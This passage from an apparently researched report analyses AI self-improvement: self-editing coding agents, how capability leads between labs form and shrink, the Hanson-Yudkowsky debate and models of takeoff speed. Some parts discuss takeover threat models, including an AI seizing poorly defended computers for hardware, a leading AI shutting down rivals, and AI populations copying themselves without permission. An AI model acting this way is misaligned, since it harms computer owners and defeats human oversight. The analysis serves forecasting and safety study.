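| Polyglot, Population-Centered Evolution | 99.4% | 100% | 0.6 |

However, repeated attempts by a single agent also solve more tasks in total than any one attempt, as Brown and colleagues found with language models. In five repeated tests on Polyglot, the selected agent from Group-Evolving Agents averaged 92%. It solved 85% of the tasks in all five tests and every task at least once. One unchanged agent covered as many tasks in five attempts as the population did with 20 variants. This agent was stronger than most of the population, but full coverage on Polyglot is still not evidence that the variants have complementary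 skills.

Chance could also produce the whole gap on SWE-bench. Suppose an agent always solves 33 of the 60 tasks, never solves eight, and has a one-in-three chance of solving each of the other 19. It will average about 39 tasks per attempt. In 20 attempts, its best score will be about 43, and it will almost certainly solve each of those 19 tasks at least once, for a coverage of 52. The real run had a median of 39, a best score of 43 and a coverage of 52.

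Yan and colleagues also measured how often a variant solved a task that both of its selected parents had failed but an earlier variant had solved. On SWE-bench, this happened 33.1% of the time with Group-Evolving Agents and 35.6% with Population-Centered Evolution. The same example would give a rate of 33%, close to both, even though its agent never learns anything. On Polyglot, the rates were 44.6% and 72.9%, and every run of Population-Centered Evolution exceeded every run of Group-Evolving Agents, so its variants probably did become more capable on that benchmark.

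The example's numbers are hypothetical, and other combinations of luck and real differences would also fit the data. A direct test would be to run one agent 20 times on the same tasks and compare its coverage with that of 20 variants. Any extra coverage by the variants would measure their complementary skills.

Population-Centered Evolution can work even if most of the gap comes from a lucky choice of words rather than better code, because comparing many attempts at a task helps to find a common fault, such as the empty submissions.

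### Changing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can edit their own code, but the instructions for proposing improvements and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. *Hyperagents* extends the system so that agents can also modify the procedure they use to propose and make changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which replays past searches to improve its strategy for exploring new ideas but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

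In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report more detailed results for AIDE², a system from their company, Weco AI. Its agents do AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving an algorithm, by repeatedly writing and testing code. An outer agent rewrites the research agent and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on data the research agent can't see. Every version has the same budget, so a higher score means more progress for the same money.

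In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version switches between several search strategies. It also reads short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It did at least as well as the engineers' agent on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was absent from the tasks used for selection.

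These gains are real, but the main run was less recursive than the paper's title suggests. The agents being improved ran on Gemini 3 Flash and never edited themselves. The engineers' agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite.

To find out whether an improved agent was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues put the version from step 47 in the outer role and compared it with the engineers' agent in three 50-step runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference. This experiment comes closest to testing whether improvement speeds itself up, and Srikanth and colleagues call it inconclusive.

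Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the base model to future work. Srikanth and colleagues cite two 2026 systems that adjust a model's weights together with its prompts or harness, but in both, a procedure separate from the agent makes the changes.

### Whether the gains level off

Improvement slows early in most of these runs. In the second SWE-bench run of Population-Centered Evolution, a variant solved 45 tasks in the third generation, and none of the 14 later variants beat it. On Polyglot, the system came within two tasks of a perfect score by the third generation in every run, so the benchmark could not show further progress. Yan and colleagues extended one Polyglot run of Group-Evolving Agents to 20 generations. The best agent, which scored 91.7%, appeared in the fourteenth generation, and the last six generations brought no improvement.

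The variants' average score often did not improve either. In the first Polyglot run of Group-Evolving Agents, variants solved an average of 47.5 tasks in the first five generations and 47.7 in the next five. In the third run, the averages were 41.4 and 41.5. This differs from the travelling wave, in which the average rises behind the leaders. In the first run, one early agent was a parent of 14 of the last 16 variants, so most of the population consisted of separate attempts to improve the same agent.

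In its main run, AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first 47 steps and two in the next 52. Some slowing is normal in any search, because each new record is harder to beat. If the initial agent and the 99 rewrites were all random draws from one fixed distribution, about 4.2 of the rewrites would set new records on average. The main run accepted seven, but two further runs accepted two and four, so the average of 4.3 is about what a search would produce if its proposals never got better.

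The fixed base model is a likely cause of some plateaus. In both runs of Population-Centered Evolution, all 20 variants failed the same nine of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, despite changes to the harness. Zhang and colleagues also think the base model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they leave open whether longer runs would bring further gains. An 80-iteration run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

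## How improvements spread between systems and how large a lead can grow

In the experiments with coding agents, a working variant joined a shared archive, and later variants could build on it immediately. Rival companies have no shared archive, so one company's improvement reaches the others when somebody copies its weights, imitates its outputs, reads its papers or hires its staff, or when a supplier sells the same improvement to everyone. How far ahead a leader can get depends on how long this takes and how fast the technology is progressing.

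### How a gain reaches other systems

Copying the weights transfers all of a model's capability at once. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run an equally capable copy, so the best open-weight model (one with published weights) sets a minimum for what every well-equipped rival can do. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also soon becomes more ordinary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models, the most capable of their time, within a year.

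Most leading developers keep their best models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so a rival who wanted the weights would have to steal them. A thief who doesn't know how the developer trained the model can use it but may be unable to build the next one. This lack of knowledge matters less as AI systems take over research, because anyone who copies a system that can design its successor also gets that ability.

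A follower needs only ordinary access to a leader's model to use distillation, which means sending that model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm with a stake in the AI industry, argues that a stronger teacher model turns part of an expensive search into a cheaper learning problem. It thinks distillation mainly shortens the final step from a strong base model to one near the frontier, so a follower still needs a good base model of its own.

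Developers can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding a model's intermediate reasoning. Sequoia expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end it. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it because they have no answers to train on, but the developer gives up the sales.

Publishing a method shares the idea, but readers still have to make it work. How much of the improvement carries over varies a lot. One harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine also worked well with other base models, while another barely helped them.

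Secrecy slows this channel less than one might expect, because anyone who buys a product can see what is possible and start working out how to do it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era began when one developer made an advance that put it ahead. Rivals then identified the advance, reproduced it and closed the gap.

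Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising experiments failed. Companies slow this spread with confidentiality agreements and generous pay for employees who stay. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Shared suppliers can raise the capability of the whole population at once. If a chip maker doubles the speed of its chips and sells them to every developer, the relative capabilities of the developers' systems need not change. But suppliers can also widen gaps when chips are scarce, because the richest customer may buy most of them. Export controls can widen gaps too, by cutting off some customers.

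A shortage of computing power slows every channel, because a follower needs computing power to run a copied model, train on the leader's answers or test a published method. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has nevertheless produced some of the strongest open-weight models. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, so having a tenth of the leader's computing power may put it only months behind. The disadvantage would matter more to a company trying to overtake the leader, because overtaking would require improvements that nobody else had found.

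### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that a leader's capability doubles every D months, on a scale that allows ratios, and that its followers are always as capable as the leader was L months ago. During those L months the leader's capability doubled L/D times, so

leader's capability / followers' capability = 2^(L/D)

| Followers' lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
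|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

Faster growth widens the gap between leaders and followers even if followers copy improvements just as quickly. A follower four months behind trails by a factor of about 1.3 if capability doubles every year, but by a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. To stay within a factor of 2 of a leader that doubles every month, followers would have to cut their lag to one month.

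AI could shorten the lag too, for example by helping followers reverse-engineer a product or write training code. It can do less to speed up chip deliveries or training runs. Followers would also be using weaker AI than the leader.

If progress keeps accelerating, a follower with a fixed time lag trails by a growing factor, equal to 2 raised to the number of doublings the leader completed during that lag. When each doubling takes two months, a follower four months behind trails by a factor of 4. If the leader's last four doublings took two months, one month, half a month and half a month, the same lag means a factor of 16.

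In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. The backward-looking gap, which is the L in the formula, is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the present frontier, which is a forecast and so less certain. The two can differ when the leader and follower improve at different rates. Suppose a leader doubles its capability every four months and a follower is half as capable. The backward-looking gap is four months. If the follower needs six months to double, the forward-looking gap is six months, and by then the leader will be 2.8 times as capable as the follower.

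A limit on the speed of progress would also limit the lead. Ord lists a cap on the monthly increase in capability as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement. If the cap let capability double at most once every four months, a rival that stayed seven months behind would trail by at most a factor of 3.4.

### Gaps between today's models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. As with IQ, a score twice as high does not mean twice the capability, but a gap between two scores can be converted into months of progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the faster pace, one point corresponds to three to four weeks of progress.

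The capability gaps among the largest American companies are small. In late April 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159, 157, 156 and 155, a spread of about three and a half months of progress. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores, so the order is unclear.

Leads are also short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, until February 2024. The top model has since changed 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 has stayed longest since GPT-4, at just over three months. These figures are for models, not companies, so they include changes within one company, such as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced its GPT-5.4 Pro. A company's lead may therefore last longer than seven weeks.

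Open-weight models are further behind. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Most capable model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 7.7 |
| 1 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 8.4 |
| 1 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 9.5 |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 7.8 |

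From 1 January to 28 May, the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months. Epoch measured this by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag grew when a new closed model came out and shrank when an open one did.

This test is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times with resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which at 15 points a year is also a little over six months, so six is probably the better value for the lead formula. With a four-month doubling, it would give a factor of 2.8 instead of 2.

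Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase since then is smaller than the difference between the lenient and strict tests, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling behind.

The same data show that a follower can get close to the leader with far less computation. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computation to train, although it labels the figure for GPT-5 speculative.

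The lag between countries is slightly longer. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Cyber capabilities matter more than most for a population of AI systems that might copy itself without permission. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. On narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the Claude models by four to seven months, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open models in AISI's earlier internal tests.

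Other comparisons give broadly similar results. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

A model can be only a few months behind the leaders and still be much less capable if the leaders have just improved sharply. AISI describes the advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as some of the largest it has seen in cyber capability. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those advances, so its lag of a few months is a poor measure of how far it was behind the new leaders. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

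The same problem appears on the company Artificial Analysis's general index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, already scored 60.

Estimates for different capabilities can also seem to conflict. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Both the estimate and the benchmark results could be accurate, since a model may do well on widely used benchmarks and still be weak at difficult cyberattacks.

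The most capable system also need not have the most copies. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A less capable model may therefore use more of the world's computing power than the leader. Similarly, small open models on Hugging Face often have as many descendants as larger ones.

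### What public data miss

Scores on public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on these benchmarks, and Epoch suggests that developers of open models do this more aggressively. Benchmarks with secret questions are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true factor may be smaller, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower scores.

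Unreleased models are a larger blind spot. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and companies may hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, is listed in Epoch's data as unreleased and has no score.

If a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, rivals who are four months behind its released models are seven months behind its internal one. If capability doubles every four months, the company's true lead is a factor of 3.4, while the lead measured from public data is a factor of 2. Delaying a release further also makes rivals wait longer before they can learn from the model's outputs. The internal model matters most for self-improvement because the company can use it to help build the next one.

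### The dispute over a lone leader

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could get ahead of all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), collects their posts.

They agreed on much of the framework. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows when competitors have unequal resources, when earlier wins make later ones easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors follow common standards, and when a winner needs inputs from other firms, which then share in its gains.

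If quality is normally distributed, adding competitors puts the best one further above the average but closer to the runner-up. The best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and 0.54 above the second best. For the best of a hundred, the figures are 2.5 and 0.36. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the runner-up can remain far behind. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added, among other things, how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next improvement.

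Yudkowsky's strongest argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), compares nations with species. The economy with the most knowledge doesn't pull steadily further ahead, he argues, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year by importing existing technology, while Australia grew at about 3%. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't enter the chimpanzee gene pool. If improvements to an AI stay within the system where they arise, as genetic improvements stay within a species, a lone leader becomes much more likely.

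In 2008 he gave several reasons to expect this. Two AIs that each learn about apples may store the concept in incompatible ways even if they run the same source code, and different designs make the problem worse. A change to one system's code may be useless in another's. An AI able to understand a rival's improvement and adapt it to its own design could already do AI research, and he expected an explosion to have started by then.

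Improvements that stay inside one system can compound. Yudkowsky imagines a leader whose nearest rival is seven days behind. If the leader's capability doubled every day, it would be 128 times as capable as the rival by the time the rival reached the leader's starting point. A leader with a large enough advantage could shut its competitors down or restrict their growth. It would have little reason to sell its improvements, because it could gain more by keeping them to itself.

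Extra hardware could start rapid self-improvement. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI is improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a large cluster. Each later improvement to its code runs on far more hardware and is more likely to lead to another. He also doubted that many small systems could substitute for one large one, since four chimpanzees together do not reason like a human.

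Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in a very valuable technology and a process for repeatedly improving its own work, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

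He applied this to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small parts that developers can add and exchange). If AI improves mainly by accumulating content and most developers follow common standards, the whole sector may grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

To win alone, a project would need a rapid series of architectural insights that its rivals lacked. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective. Hanson considered even this far too little for an obscure project to take over the world, and he saw no sign of such a series in AI research. He also expected AI designs to become less varied, because new technologies usually begin with many incompatible versions and then settle on a standard.

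The two also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if an explosion took two years and others noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the system. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has happened before.

### Which side the evidence favours

Evidence on how improvements spread mostly favours Hanson. AI designs have converged, with nearly all leading language models based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017. Learned content also moves between systems more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Developers fine-tune one another's published weights. They also use distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. This works even between different architectures because the models all read and write ordinary text, so they don't need to store a concept such as "apple"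 in the same way.

By 2013, Yudkowsky had already moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms. This helped persuade Yudkowsky that growth across many systems was "not completely unthinkable", though he still thought a single leader was more likely.

Important insights have given their discoverers only short leads. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch finds that progress at the frontier sped up around the time such models appeared, yet o1 kept its lead for just over three months. In cyber capabilities, two companies made exceptional jumps in the same month. GPT-4 led for much longer, but the frontier was then rising only about half as fast.

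Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the kind of system that would emerge. He doubted that AI could do a job such as biology research at a human level while remaining a narrow specialist, and the leading models today are general. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. The success of models trained on raw text counts against that claim. But Hanson also thought that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans already know, and today's models do so by training on human writing.

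The core of Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that do their own AI research. It remains untested, because people did much of the research behind the models compared here. In the AIDE² experiments, an improved research agent was not measurably better than the engineers' agent at making further improvements. If a company developed an agent that was better at this, comparisons of released models might not reveal it for months.

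The systems in a population will improve together, as Hanson expected, only if imitation speeds up along with progress. The evidence that this is happening is mixed. By Epoch's measure, frontier capability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, but Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind has grown from 3 months to 4. In AISI's cyber tests, the lag has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

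## What the distribution implies for the chance and speed of rapid growth

When AI systems do AI research, the effect of a few exceptional members of the population depends on how their work combines with everyone else's. If the work splits into many independent tasks, such as fixing thousands of bugs, progress depends on the members' total output. If the best idea replaces all the others, as when a lab adopts the best of many proposed training methods, progress depends only on the best member. If a result needs every stage of a process to work, the worst-performed stage limits progress.

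Suppose a thousand systems have lognormally distributed capability, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, so each increase of one standard deviation multiplies capability by about 2.7. The table shows typical results.

| | Sum of all members | Best member | Weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of 1,000 systems | 1,650 | 24 | 0.04 |
| Change if the population doubles | +100% | +21% | −18% |
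| Change if the best system becomes twice as capable | +1.5% | +100% | None |

The 21% gain depends on the added systems being new variants, not exact copies. The last column is less realistic, because a developer can switch off the worst system. The weakest link is more often a stage of the work that AI does badly, or an input such as chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a weak link as two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. They expect such cases to cause growth spurts that stall until AI also starts improving the other process.

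Even a sum can come mostly from a few members. If each member's output is proportional to its capability raised to the power k, the top 1% of a large lognormal population produces a share of

Φ(kσ − 2.33)

where σ is the standard deviation on the log scale and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. With σ at 1, the top 1% produces 9% of the output when output is proportional to capability, 37% when it goes with the square and 75% when it goes with the cube.

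Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from earlier work that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. The leading closed models were about eight points ahead of the best open-weight ones in early 2026. On this estimate, the same computing power would yield three to eleven times as much research labour with the closed model. The estimate is out of date, and it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

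### How much the best researchers matter

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much human researchers differ in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model separates taste from coding and treats it as lognormal. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.42 on the log scale. If researchers' contributions added up, the top 1% would supply about 3% of the total.

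Salaries are a poor measure of taste, so the $100 million packages Meta allegedly offered to poach OpenAI's top researchers are weak evidence of a much wider spread. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* attributes such offers partly to a race in which anything that slightly improves a lab's chances may be worth a lot. Top researchers also know trade secrets, and many manage teams.

The AI Futures model assumes that AI replaces every researcher whose taste it surpasses, and then averages taste across the whole lab. The next table applies this rule to a lab of a thousand researchers and compares the average with the best taste available. The median human has a taste of 1.

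| Taste of the AI | Average in the lab | Best in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Equal to the median researcher | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Equal to the 90th percentile | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Equal to the 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Twice the 99.9th percentile | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Better AI taste speeds up research long before it reaches the level of the best human if the average quality of judgement matters, but if only the best judgement matters, AI taste adds nothing until it passes that level, and from then on progress depends on the AI alone. Real labs are probably somewhere in between, because a few senior people set directions that many others carry out. A lab could therefore see little benefit from AI taste for years and then a large benefit within one or two model generations.

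### The growth equation and its two brakes

Most recent models of AI improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a technology ten times as advanced improves by the same absolute amount per year, so its percentage growth rate is a tenth as high.

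With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. Ord explains how AI labour can change this:

1. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power, C, into research labour. If AI does all the research, L equals C × A.
2. Substituting this for L gives a rate of improvement of δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) when computing power is fixed.
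4. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Each time A doubles, the time to the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β−λ). The following table uses λ = 0.6 and a first doubling time of one year.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% longer | 30 years |
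| 0.6 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a date at which the curve becomes vertical. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation might still describe a long period of growth before growth reaches some limit.

Economists have found that the second brake, the rising difficulty of research, is strong. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research effort, according to the studies Cunningham and colleagues review. In this model, an intelligence explosion would therefore need AI labour to grow fast enough to outweigh that difficulty.

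*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound across development cycles. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because developers keep buying more chips.

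### Where an average hides the spread

The equation uses a single efficiency for all systems, as if they were equally capable. This causes no error if output is proportional to capability, because total output then depends only on mean capability. It causes a large error if output rises more than proportionally with capability.

Suppose that research output is proportional to the cube of capability, and that two populations have the same size and average capability. In one, all members are equally capable. In the other, capability is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The unequal population produces about 20 times as much research. If the rate of improvement scales with research output to the power λ, and λ is 0.6, it improves about six times as fast. If its standard deviation then rose to 1.2 with the same mean, its output would rise by a further factor of 3.7, and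 measurements of average capability would not detect the change.

Growth is also more likely to accelerate when labour rises more steeply with A. If labour grows with the cube of A, growth speeds up when 3λ is greater than β, which is a much easier condition to meet.

When only the best member's result counts, adding copies hardly raises that result, so the effective value of λ is close to zero. Growth would then depend on whether new variants are better than the current best member, and the population average would be of little use in predicting that.

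The AI Futures Project avoids some of this difficulty by tracking research taste directly. Its forecasters ask what would happen after full automation if taste improved while coding ability and computing power stayed fixed. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take less time than the last if taste improved faster than ideas became harder to find. With the project's median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, and in 17% each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before.

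These differences compound quickly. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years when each is 20% longer than the last, and 3.2 years when each is 30% shorter. Both calculations ignore growth in computing power and the limits of intelligence. The full model includes growth in computing power, so it forecasts faster progress than taste alone would produce. Only some of the model's values are based on data, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

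### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, which Ord considers a decisive weakness for the most explosive cases. A system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work, so AI research improves in rounds, and each round takes some time.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A². If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead improves in rounds that each take one unit of time and add A², the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A is finite at every date. It stays finite however large the improvements are, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

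A singularity is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. Ord's Singularity Theorem is that A reaches a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- The improvements add up to infinity, so that A eventually passes every level.

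If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements sum to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every level before that date.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

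Ord illustrates the theorem with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, artificial researchers work out how to double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which the speed is infinite.

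Suppose no round can take less than a month, because a factory has to make the new chips. The first five rounds still take 46.5 months, but every later round takes one month. Growth is then exponential, with a doubling every month, so there is no singularity.

| Doublings of speed | Increase in speed | Date without a minimum | Date with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | Month 46.5 | Month 46.5 |
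| 10 | 1,000 times | Month 48.0 | Month 51.5 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 times | Month 48.0 | Month 61.5 |

The minimum delays a thousandfold increase by only three and a half months. Ord's theorem is therefore a strong argument against a vertical growth curve but a weak one against dangerously fast growth, and Ord warns against taking comfort from it. Research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the curve's shape.

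The theorem matters for a population whose best member is a newly trained model. Suppose each round takes four months of research followed by two months of training and testing, and only the research speeds up. If research speed doubles every round, the rounds take 6 months, then 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and never less than two. A larger population can shorten the research, or raise the gain per round by offering more candidates to choose from. But it can't build on its new best member until someone has trained that member and identified it as the best. Testing candidates in parallel doesn't remove this wait, so a round takes at least as long as a single training run and a reliable test.

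Some loops are much faster because an agent can rewrite its harness in seconds. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. The coding-agent experiments fit this expectation because most of their gains came within a few rounds.

Given these limits, Ord thinks growth could plausibly start out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. It would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off at a ceiling. That ceiling could be the limit of intelligence itself or a much lower limit set by chips, training data or the type of algorithm.

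In the continuous equation, growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Ord's example is a population of A researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A × log A, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Accelerating growth therefore does not prove that a singularity is approaching. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that pace, A would still be finite at every date.

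### A simulation of rare discoveries

Smooth equations also leave out luck. A population may search for a long time with little success and then make one discovery that suddenly changes its capability. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav simulates such jumps with a single AI that searches for better versions of itself.

Each point in the simulation's grid stands for an algorithm, and its height is that algorithm's intelligence. The AI starts at a random point. In every step, it first moves to a higher neighbouring point if there is one, then examines a block of points around it and jumps to the highest. The block gets larger as the AI's intelligence rises. The AI's resources also grow by 0.1% per step, which multiplies its intelligence by about eight over the 2,048 steps of a run.

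Nine of the 14 runs had at least one sudden jump after the first step. Four had one, four had two and one had three. In one run, the second jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. Jumps seemed to be larger, later and more frequent in larger grids, although the grid with the most dimensions had only two jumps, both medium-sized and fairly early.

The simulation shows that steady growth in resources can produce sudden gains in capability. A higher peak may stay just out of reach for hundreds of steps, until the search range grows enough to include it. This mechanism could matter for real systems. In the Polyglot experiments, single edits sometimes raised an agent's score by almost a third of the maximum score.

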